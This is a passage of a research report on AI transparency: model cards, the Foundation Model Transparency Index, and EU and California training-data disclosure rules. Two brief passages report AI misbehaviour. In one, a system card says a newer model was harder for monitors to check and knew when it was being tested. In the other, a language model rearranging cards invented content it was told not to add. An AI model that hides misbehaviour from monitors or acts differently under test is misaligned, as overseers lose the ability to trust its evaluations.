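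Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used race as an input, while none of the eight without it did. If DocML had no effect and the same three people would have written about ethics anyway, the chance that all three would be in the DocML group is (8 × 7 × 6)/(16 × 15 × 14), or one in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three had no access to DocML until the end of the second task. Excluding that person raises the chance to one in five.

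The prompts did not make the cards more accurate. The DocML group fixed nine of a possible 24 contradictions (three for each of eight participants), and the other group fixed ten. During the first task, six of the eight DocML participants kept the card and the notebook consistent with each other, compared with two of eight in the other group, largely because DocML stores the card's text inside the notebook.

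The experiment offers modest support for using prompts to get people to consider a neglected section. It lasted about an hour, with participants under observation, and the researchers say it gives limited insight into how prompts would work in ordinary use. A developer who sees the same reminder every week may learn to dismiss it, or to type a sentence just to clear it.

### Cards that software writes

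Automated filling has a much larger effect, but only on information that software can easily supply. Two model-building tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, appear to have generated 542 (85%) of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, since the text of those sections exactly matched the tools' standard wording. Without those 542 sections, about 0.3% of cards would have had an environmental section instead of 2.0%.

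The same process probably helped make cards more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, up from 43% in 2022. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Many models on the site are derivatives, made by adapting an existing model, for instance by training it further on a small dataset. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as that of the model it came from. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

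Laufer and colleagues found this wording only for certain kinds of derivative, which suggests that software libraries write a card by default when people use them to make those derivatives. This default seems to act as a floor by producing cards where many publishers might otherwise have written nothing. The short cards are not necessarily a sign of carelessness, since readers can often find the rest in the original model's card. But further training can change how a model behaves, so the original's test results may no longer apply.

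Software does not help developers complete model cards if it cannot access the information they need. Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, can copy statistics and test results into a card from a developer's code, but Bhat and colleagues found only one GitHub repository that used it. They suspect this was because it offered too little help with the sections on intentions and ethical concerns, which developers have to write themselves.

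Language models can now also draft those sections. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, removed the cards from 48 well-documented models and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any associated papers. Gemini had to cite a source for each piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where it found too little. Of the 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The research papers affected the quality most, and configuration files had little effect.

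Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes, but they can only use what somebody has written down. If nobody tested a model on older patients, no program can fill in the result. A program that marks the result as unknown would still be more useful than one that leaves it blank, for the same reason that CISA wants SBOM authors to mark unknown information.

### Do fuller cards attract users?

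Popular models tend to have fuller cards. Liang and colleagues found that cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Among sentiment models, Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 (where 1 is a perfect match) between how fully a card covered the template and the model's download rank. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the 100 most popular models on Hugging Face and the next 270, but all of those had more than 5,000 downloads a month.

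A good model card may attract users, or publishers may write more once their models have users. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether adding cards increases downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

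Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving hid the effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart, in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022, and the holiday on 24 November fell within three weeks of both. The control models also went through the holiday. The evidence that a fuller card attracts users therefore comes from 16 models.

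If users reward a model card only weakly, a publisher has little to gain from even 40 minutes of work. That would fit the worked example above, in which firms withhold detail when it costs more than buyers will pay for it.

A research paper may be a better predictor of a full card. In the AIBOM study, 49% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset had information on technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. Researchers who have written a paper have usually already run tests and described their data, so the card takes them less work. However, Bhat and colleagues found that 45 of their 132 documents pointed to a paper without summarising its key information, which leaves out readers who cannot follow academic writing.

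### Can a template make a good card worse?

The studies above do not follow publishers who wrote detailed cards before adopting a template, which is the comparison that would reveal a ceiling. In a related study, Toma and colleagues used a language model to rearrange 48 detailed cards from popular models. They first broke each card down into a checklist of separate facts, typically 69. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking then moved the text into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, plus two for usage instructions and hardware requirements. They told it to keep everything and add nothing.

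The typical card lost 4.5% of its facts, or about three of 69. Six cards lost none, while the worst lost 52.1%. Some of the lost facts didn't matter, such as links to other parts of the page. Others were useful, including advice to add commas to a text so that a speech model would pause, and explanations of why developers had run a particular test.

The rearranged cards also gained material that the original authors had not written. In 15 of the 48, the language model invented or expanded the list of intended users. It added unsupported material to 15 ethics sections, and in ten cards it copied in the template's description of what the section should contain. This padding would raise a count of filled sections while making the cards less reliable.

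These errors came from a language model that failed to follow its instructions, so they do not show that a developer with the same template would write a worse card. A more relevant result for template design is that about a tenth of the typical rearranged card ended up under "Additional Information", a section for anything that fitted nowhere else. If a template had no such section, authors might leave that material out.

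Authors do not seem to feel bound by the headings. Five of the eight DocML users added sections, such as a description of the problem the model was meant to solve. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in its 100 cards, including 97 for usage information. This variety makes cards hard to compare, but it also suggests that Hugging Face's template has not limited authors to its own items.

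Derivative models have shorter cards, and Laufer and colleagues found that authors use templates and generated text more often as one model descends from another. This could be evidence of a ceiling, but a derivative often has a different publisher from the original, so a shorter card need not mean that anyone has cut back.

Hugging Face repositories keep earlier versions of their files, so a researcher could compare cards before and after they switched to the template, counting both the facts the template covers and those it doesn't. Relatively few cards are long enough to lose much information in the switch. Of the 1,000 popular models from which Toma and colleagues drew their sample, only 231 had English cards with at least 1,000 words of description.

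## What do leading AI companies disclose when no minimum binds them?

Most publishers on Hugging Face are small, and few people use their models. The companies behind the most widely used models have more staff to write documentation and more secrets to protect. Until the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, they could largely choose what to publish. The best record of their choices is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since October 2023, most recently in December 2025. ("Foundation model" means roughly what the EU calls a GPAI model.)

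### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles misuse. Two researchers score each company separately on every indicator and then settle their differences. In 2025 their separate scores agreed 89% of the time. Each company receives its draft scores and can correct them or disclose more, and this stage raised the average 2025 score by nearly ten points.

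Every point counts equally. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use, as all 13 companies did in 2025, and one for disclosing how much computing power the final training run used, as only IBM and Writer did. Since 2025, a company that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can also earn the point by saying so and naming the party that has it. A company that says it is withholding the information earns no point.

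The average score was 37 for ten companies in 2023, 58 for 14 companies in 2024 and 41 for 13 companies in 2025.

The 2024 rise was measured on the same 100 indicators. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies used those reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this information was easy to provide, such as several companies' clarification that they did not use human labour to create training data. Still, a voluntary list with a public ranking got companies to disclose more without any law.

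### Why the average fell in 2025

The 2025 average is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers changed the indicators, the companies and how they gathered information.

Nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as those that require the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

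| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who drafted the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Not scored | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Down by under 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −14 | Company |
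| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | Not scored | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | New | Researchers |

Changes in which companies were included explain about two-thirds of the 17-point fall. Five companies with fairly high scores left after 2024, which lowered the average by about three points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 and lowered it by another eight or nine. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49, and Mistral accounts for most of that drop.

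Scores also depend on who writes the report. All 14 companies in the 2024 index wrote their own. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to write one, so the researchers drafted six more. Company-written reports scored about twice as high, partly because they can include facts that outsiders could not find. Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

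For the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, to 54. IBM and Writer rose a lot while Meta and OpenAI fell sharply, so the lower average does not reflect a general retreat. The stricter indicators can't explain why the gap between IBM and Meta grew from four points in 2024 to 64 a year later.

### What companies stopped disclosing

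Some of the declines happened because companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, with emissions equivalent to 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its newer model, and wrote instead that its computing providers had sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously reported as 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). AI21 still had the third-highest score.

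OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated systems caught users who broke OpenAI's rules, while the card for its later model o3 contained much less about this. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar list for Llama 4.

The companies kept the older documents but disclosed less about the new model than about its predecessor, so people using the new one are worse informed. It is not always clear, however, that a change in disclosure is a loss. Meta used to disclose the number of chips it trained on, 16,000, and now gives only the type of chip and the total time, 7.38 million chip-hours. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial withdrawal, but someone estimating the energy used would probably prefer the chip-hours.

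Companies have become more open about withholding information. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Anthropic described the information for 27 as proprietary. One of Google's reasons was that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, which is the "proprietary cost" in the model of voluntary disclosure above.

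### Five companies in the middle

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI companies set up to work on the safety of advanced AI. Five of its members are in the index: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues place them in the exact middle of the 2025 ranking, but by final score they rank fourth to seventh and ninth, because DeepSeek is one point ahead of Meta. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

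The change in scores since 2023 gives this reading some support. In 2023 the five companies scored between 12 and 54, averaging 38. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, and the average was still 38. Amazon rose from last place, while Meta and OpenAI fell from near the top. This closely resembles the worked example in which ten firms settle at 40 and the mean hardly moves, but no law required these companies to disclose any of the 100 items.

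The members might also have coordinated through the forum, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for this, and Meta's answers differ considerably from those of the other four. The other companies are more alike in pairs: OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. The clustering could also be luck. Five companies picked at random from the 13 would all fall within six neighbouring places only about 3% of the time, but the researchers compared the companies in at least six ways, which makes it more likely that one striking pattern would appear by chance.

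A more serious alternative is that the five companies find the same things easy to disclose and have similar secrets to protect. Compared with the other companies, they scored much lower on disclosing what goes into a model and slightly higher on disclosing its use and consequences, where a large legal and policy staff helps. They earned points where disclosure was easy and gave them up where rivals could learn something, but which points they earned would not matter if they only wanted a respectable rank.

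The companies at the top of the table also fit this account. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM, Writer and AI21 also sell mainly to businesses, which may ask about training data before they buy.

Cost probably explains which items the five disclose, but reputation may explain why none of them is at the bottom of the ranking. Amazon's score more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, which seems better explained by its public last place than by costs. But xAI and Midjourney scored 14 and wrote no report, so not every company worries about a low rank. Larger and better-known companies may feel the pressure more, as the larger credit card issuers did when lawmakers threatened a rate cap in 1991.

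### Did signing the EU Code make companies more open?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that signed at least part of it averaged 45 in the index, compared with 33.8 for those that did not.

Signing the Code probably did not cause the 11-point gap between signatories and the other companies. The seven companies that wrote their own reports did so in May and June 2025, before the Code was final, and the Act's penalties for these companies did not start until August 2026. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had no influence on the 2025 scores. Only eight companies signed, including xAI, which signed in part. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to four points, and without IBM and Writer, the signatories score slightly lower than the rest. Mistral, the only company in the index based in the EU, signed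 the whole Code and scored 18.

Companies that already disclose more may also be more willing to sign, since signing is less of a burden for them. The Code provides for little public disclosure. It encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation they prepare, which is weaker than a recommended item on most disclosure lists. Still, it may already have changed what some companies write about. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code names, to its safety framework, though that would not necessarily raise Google's score.

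### System cards, missing and very long

A system card is the longer report on safety and capabilities that some AI companies publish with a major model. No general law required one in early 2025, and some companies missed their own standards. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. British lawmakers criticised the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta disclosed less overall and never published a technical report for Llama 4, but its model card put the emissions from training at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a figure that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not give.

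By 2026 the largest developers were publishing a great deal about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, is 319 pages long. Two days later the company published corrections with a changelog. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's November card, for version 5.2, covers biological threats, cyberattacks, alignment, safeguards against misuse and attacks on AI agents. It also includes a report by METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and an assessment of the model's own welfare.

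Some of what companies disclose is unflattering. OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's "monitorability" (how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour) was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also described how the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment tests can show. Publishing such findings may help the company gain researchers' trust or protect it if something goes wrong later.

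The cards contain much less about how companies build their models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the 2025 index, Anthropic had earned no points for disclosure about computing power or the properties of its training data. Safety testing is partly meant to reassure customers and governments, whereas details of the training data can help competitors and people suing over copyright.

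How companies rank depends heavily on which items the list contains. *AI Transparency Atlas*, which gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, scores xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%. In the index, xAI tied for last with 14 points. The two studies looked at different models, and xAI may have improved, but the choice of items probably explains much of such a large change in a few months.

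Long cards also leave out much of what happens after release. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations, found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Leading companies had made moderate progress on reporting incidents, and the rest had made only limited progress. The report also found that companies measure environmental effects in different ways and called standards crucial, which is one argument for a minimum list.

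The 2026 cards are no longer purely voluntary, because California and the EU have passed laws that require some disclosure about the risks of the most advanced models. The 2025 index is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose by choice.

### A fall with no list to blame

By December 2025, the average transparency score of the five Frontier Model Forum members had fallen to 38, from 50 a year earlier. All five scores fell, and the gap between the highest and lowest narrowed. If a regulator had published a binding minimum list that January, critics could have taken these results as evidence that the list had become a ceiling. There was no such list, so the fall must have had other causes, including stricter indicators, competition and lawsuits over training data. Any later drop under a binding list could have those causes too.

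The index could help to show whether a minimum raises disclosure or becomes a ceiling. Its researchers deliberately aligned the 2025 training-data indicators with the form the EU now requires developers to complete, but that form has no equivalent to the indicators on computing power and energy. If the EU's form raises disclosure of the items it covers, the training-data scores should rise. If it also crowds out other disclosures, the same companies should disclose less about computing power and energy than similar companies outside the EU's rules.

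Few companies could show such a drop, however. Five of the 13 scored three or fewer of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, and two of those scored none. IBM scored all 34, so its disclosure could fall the most.

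## What have the first binding AI disclosure minimums produced?

The first two binding minimum disclosure lists for AI are the EU form behind the index's 2025 training-data questions, which has applied to new general-purpose AI (GPAI) models since August 2025, and California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. Most large developers have published something under these rules, including companies that had disclosed very little before. But few of the large developers' documents cover everything on the EU's list, and the best-known California filings are even vaguer.

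### What the EU template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, including for free and open-source models. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission approved the template in July 2025 after a consultation that drew over 430 responses.

The opening section identifies the provider and the model and gives the types and rough size of the training data. The longer middle section covers where the data came from, and the detail it requires depends on the source. The last section covers how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

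| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Other public datasets | General description |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and its type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
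| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Names of the GPAI models that produced it, if they are on the market |

The Commission varied the detail required for each type of data to protect trade secrets. It reasoned that rightsholders who sign a licence already know about it, so the public summary can be brief. That makes sense for copyright, but a developer that licenses its data reveals much less than one that uses public datasets, and a reader judging a model's biases needs to know about both types of data.

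Some of the thresholds are also generous. A public dataset counts as "large" only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that drew equally on 40 public text datasets, at 2.5% each, would not have to name any of them. Providers report the size of their text data in one of three bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so leading models probably all fall into that band.

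The domain list is the most demanding item. If a large company crawled five million domains, it would have to list 500,000 of them. Small and medium-sized firms must list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so a small firm with the same crawl would list 1,000.

The Commission did not intend any of this as a limit. Most parts of the template have an optional box for further comments, with suggestions such as listing extra domain names and the addresses of individual works. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site.

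Open Future, an advocacy group, recognised much of the structure of its own proposed blueprint in the template. But it complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced precise figures with broad ranges. Unlike the G7, the Commission did not need every party's agreement, so a list can lose detail even when no party has a veto.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of older models have until August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used a particular work.

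### How researchers grade the summaries

The fullest assessment is Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. It splits the template into 242 points, counting the provider's name and its contact details separately, for example. An evaluator scores each point 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance.

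The points determine two grades. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on the summary. The two grades roughly separate completeness from usable content, except that clarity counts towards transparency.

The researchers score optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that go further. A provider that filled in only the required fields could therefore lose marks, so a C does not prove a breach. The researchers also skip questions that do not apply. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, has little to disclose under the template, and its summary scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. A second person checked each set of scores instead of scoring independently, so the absence of any disagreement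 is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable.

By January 2026 the researchers had found only five documents to grade. The best, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Summaries from Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI also did well. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though the researchers were not sure that Microsoft meant it as its official summary. Asked about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

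A search found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI more than five months after the duty to publish them took effect. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rule required. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article on Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary.

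### From five summaries to eighty

That changed as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of the 39 summaries a C for transparency and a grade between C- and D for usefulness. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is part of Trinity College Dublin.

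By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64.

| Grade | Summaries with this transparency grade | Summaries with this usefulness grade |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

All six companies that had published nothing in January now had at least one graded summary. This is unusually good evidence that the minimum raised disclosure, since it covers the same companies before and after a known date. Several much smaller teams had finished by January, which makes it less likely that the six companies needed the year to gather information about their data. The duty seems to have achieved little until the AI Office could impose fines.

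The minimum also raised disclosure by Midjourney and xAI, which had tied for last place in the transparency index. Both have published summaries. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

Coverage did not improve, however. The lab thought about 20 models lacked a required summary in August and 46 in December, and about two-thirds of models had one on both dates. The counts of missing summaries are uncertain. The lab calls its analysis preliminary, found some summaries only by accident, and said in August that it planned to treat more model variants as separate models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suggest in *Recommendations* that the AI Office host every summary on one portal, which would also show how many are missing.

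Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries. Some cover early Phi models, which it released long before August 2025, and it had until 2027 to publish those. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries and Anthropic for six.

Another four of the models on the missing list are IBM's and two are Writer's, and the lab lists no summary from either company. IBM and Writer were the two highest-scoring companies in the 2025 index. The lab may have overlooked their summaries, or the companies may have published the same information in another form. In either case, a company's record of voluntary disclosure is a poor guide to whether it has filled in the EU's form.

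### Who goes beyond the template, and who falls short

Small companies and national open-model projects received most of the best grades. Pleias received A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative also scored highly. Because the grades count optional fields, these providers probably had to disclose more than the minimum to score so well. SpeakLeash, for example, used an optional box to explain that its data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Such projects often want outsiders to reuse their work, and a developer that trains on public datasets gives away little by naming them.

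Large companies use the optional boxes mostly to reassure readers. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI adds that it applies some websites' opt-out signals to public datasets and consults a US government list of piracy sites when choosing what to exclude. It marks most of the other optional boxes "N/A".

Large companies leave out required items. As of August, AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that listed the websites it crawled. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Mistral did not name its crawler. The lab also objected to statements such as Microsoft's that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which do not tell readers whether the company used it.

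Part of the dispute over domain names stems from the Commission's drafting. The template's instructions require a list of domain names, but the accompanying notice describes a "summary list" in "summarized narrative form". MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope soon after publication. OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra is a narrative with no domain names. It describes the most relevant domains as including academic and patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". OpenAI's reading seems hard to defend, because the instructions give "example.com" as a sample entry and suggest a downloadable file.

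The list does not look like a ceiling in these results, because the large companies still fall short of it. But they may be settling at a lower standard than the written one, since a company has little reason to improve a format that causes it no trouble. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, from GPT-5.2 in July to GPT-6 Astra in September, received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's grades barely changed across eight summaries.

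### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

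Virkkunen's description covers missing forms and unanswered questions, but not vague forms. If the office keeps to those priorities, a thin summary will be the easiest way to avoid attention, and the effective minimum will be much lower than the template's requirements. If the office orders one large company to publish its domain list, others will probably publish theirs. The Commission has also reserved the right to revise the template as technology and markets change.

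### The documentation that stays private

Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for downstream firms, which build products on the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this documentation. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that the Code is voluntary, unlike the training-data template. Providers that don't use the Code's form must still document their models some other way.

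The form covers much that the public template omits, including the model's architecture, its size, and the computing power and energy used in training. Downstream firms receive some of this information, but the figures on computing power and energy go only to the authorities, and only on request. Companies do not have to publish the completed form.

This arrangement may suit a regulator investigating a dangerous model, and companies may answer more frankly if rivals cannot read the answers. But outside researchers cannot check the forms, just as they cannot check the SBOMs that medical device makers send to the FDA. Private filing could also raise or lower voluntary disclosure. A company that has already calculated its energy use for officials can publish the figure with almost no extra work, or it can tell journalists that it has given the figure to the proper authority.

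### California's twelve topics

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. The law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites, including "a high-level summary of the datasets" they used (California Legislature, 2024). According to an early California State Assembly analysis, the bill was meant to help Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy. A coalition of business groups opposed the early bill unless lawmakers amended it.

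Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the 12 topics that the summary must cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
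- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 covers AI systems released since January 2022, with no exemption for small companies or open models. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) warns that the law may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition to enforce it.

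California requires some information that the EU template does not, such as the date on which a developer first used a dataset. But it provides no form, no thresholds and no definition of "high-level", so each developer decides how much detail is enough.

### What companies posted in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers all of the company's systems together. It touches on all 12 topics but names no dataset, and its entry on processing says that OpenAI uses "a variety of techniques". The filing would score full marks on a completeness checklist, although a reader learns almost nothing from it.

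Anthropic's filing is longer but still vague, though Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, considers it possibly the best among its peers. Anthropic says its datasets contain "billions of tokens", which is probably too low by a factor of thousands if its models resemble Llama 3. It refers readers to the system cards for the collection period, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also writes that the data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which is true of any dataset.

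Johnston noticed that the filing resembled text written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and an AI detector classified the entire filing as machine-written. That would matter little if the answers were precise. A more serious criticism is that the filing mentions data from web crawling and third parties but not the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. Anthropic might argue that a high-level summary need not list the books separately.

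Filings from xAI, which Popular AI also cites, and from smaller developers follow the same pattern. xAI lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) covers the topics in numbered order but describes its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

Goodwin reported in January that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what the leading companies would post, and would probably base their own filings on it. Because the statute leaves the right amount of detail open, the first prominent filings become a focal point for later ones. Copying is not the only explanation for how general the statements are, since Inflection AI posted an equally general one on 22 December 2025, before the law took effect. Lawyers working separately may well interpret "high-level summary" the same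 way.

### One company, two lists

OpenAI has responded to both laws, so its answers can be set side by side.

| Topic | California filing, all systems | EU summary, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "trillions of tokens" of all types | Highest band for text, images, audio and video |
| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl, with no version |
| Crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot, with its purpose and behaviour |
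| Websites | Not mentioned | Categories of site, no domain names |
| Synthetic data | Used | Generated partly by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Collection period | Since about 2018 | About March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled data |
| Licensed data | Data from partners | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", with a note on partnerships |

OpenAI was more informative wherever the EU template has a specific field, such as the crawler's name or the models that generated synthetic data. The EU's larger fines and the eight extra months OpenAI had to prepare may also have contributed. But despite the threat of fines, OpenAI gave general answers where it could and added an "Other" box to one of the template's yes-or-no questions.

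The dates are hard to reconcile. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date presumably comes from pages that other organisations had archived, but the template puts such archives in a different section. Neither document explains the difference. Readers would notice it only by comparing both lists, and someone at OpenAI would have to resolve it.

### Did the rules add anything?

Anthropic had written about its training data before either law applied. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the Claude 4 system card explained that the company's web crawler follows websites' crawling instructions and avoids password-protected pages. The report adds that Anthropic's privacy documentation did not identify the specific sources used for Claude 4. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) described how the company trains its models and how it might use personal data from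 third parties.

The California filing added little to this. The EU rule added more, because Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a single model and gives the date it went on sale in the EU and a size range for each type of data. Separate summaries let readers compare models, and the AI Accountability Lab found important differences between models in the same family. But in the lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's section on general information scored 74% for completeness and only 48% for clarity.

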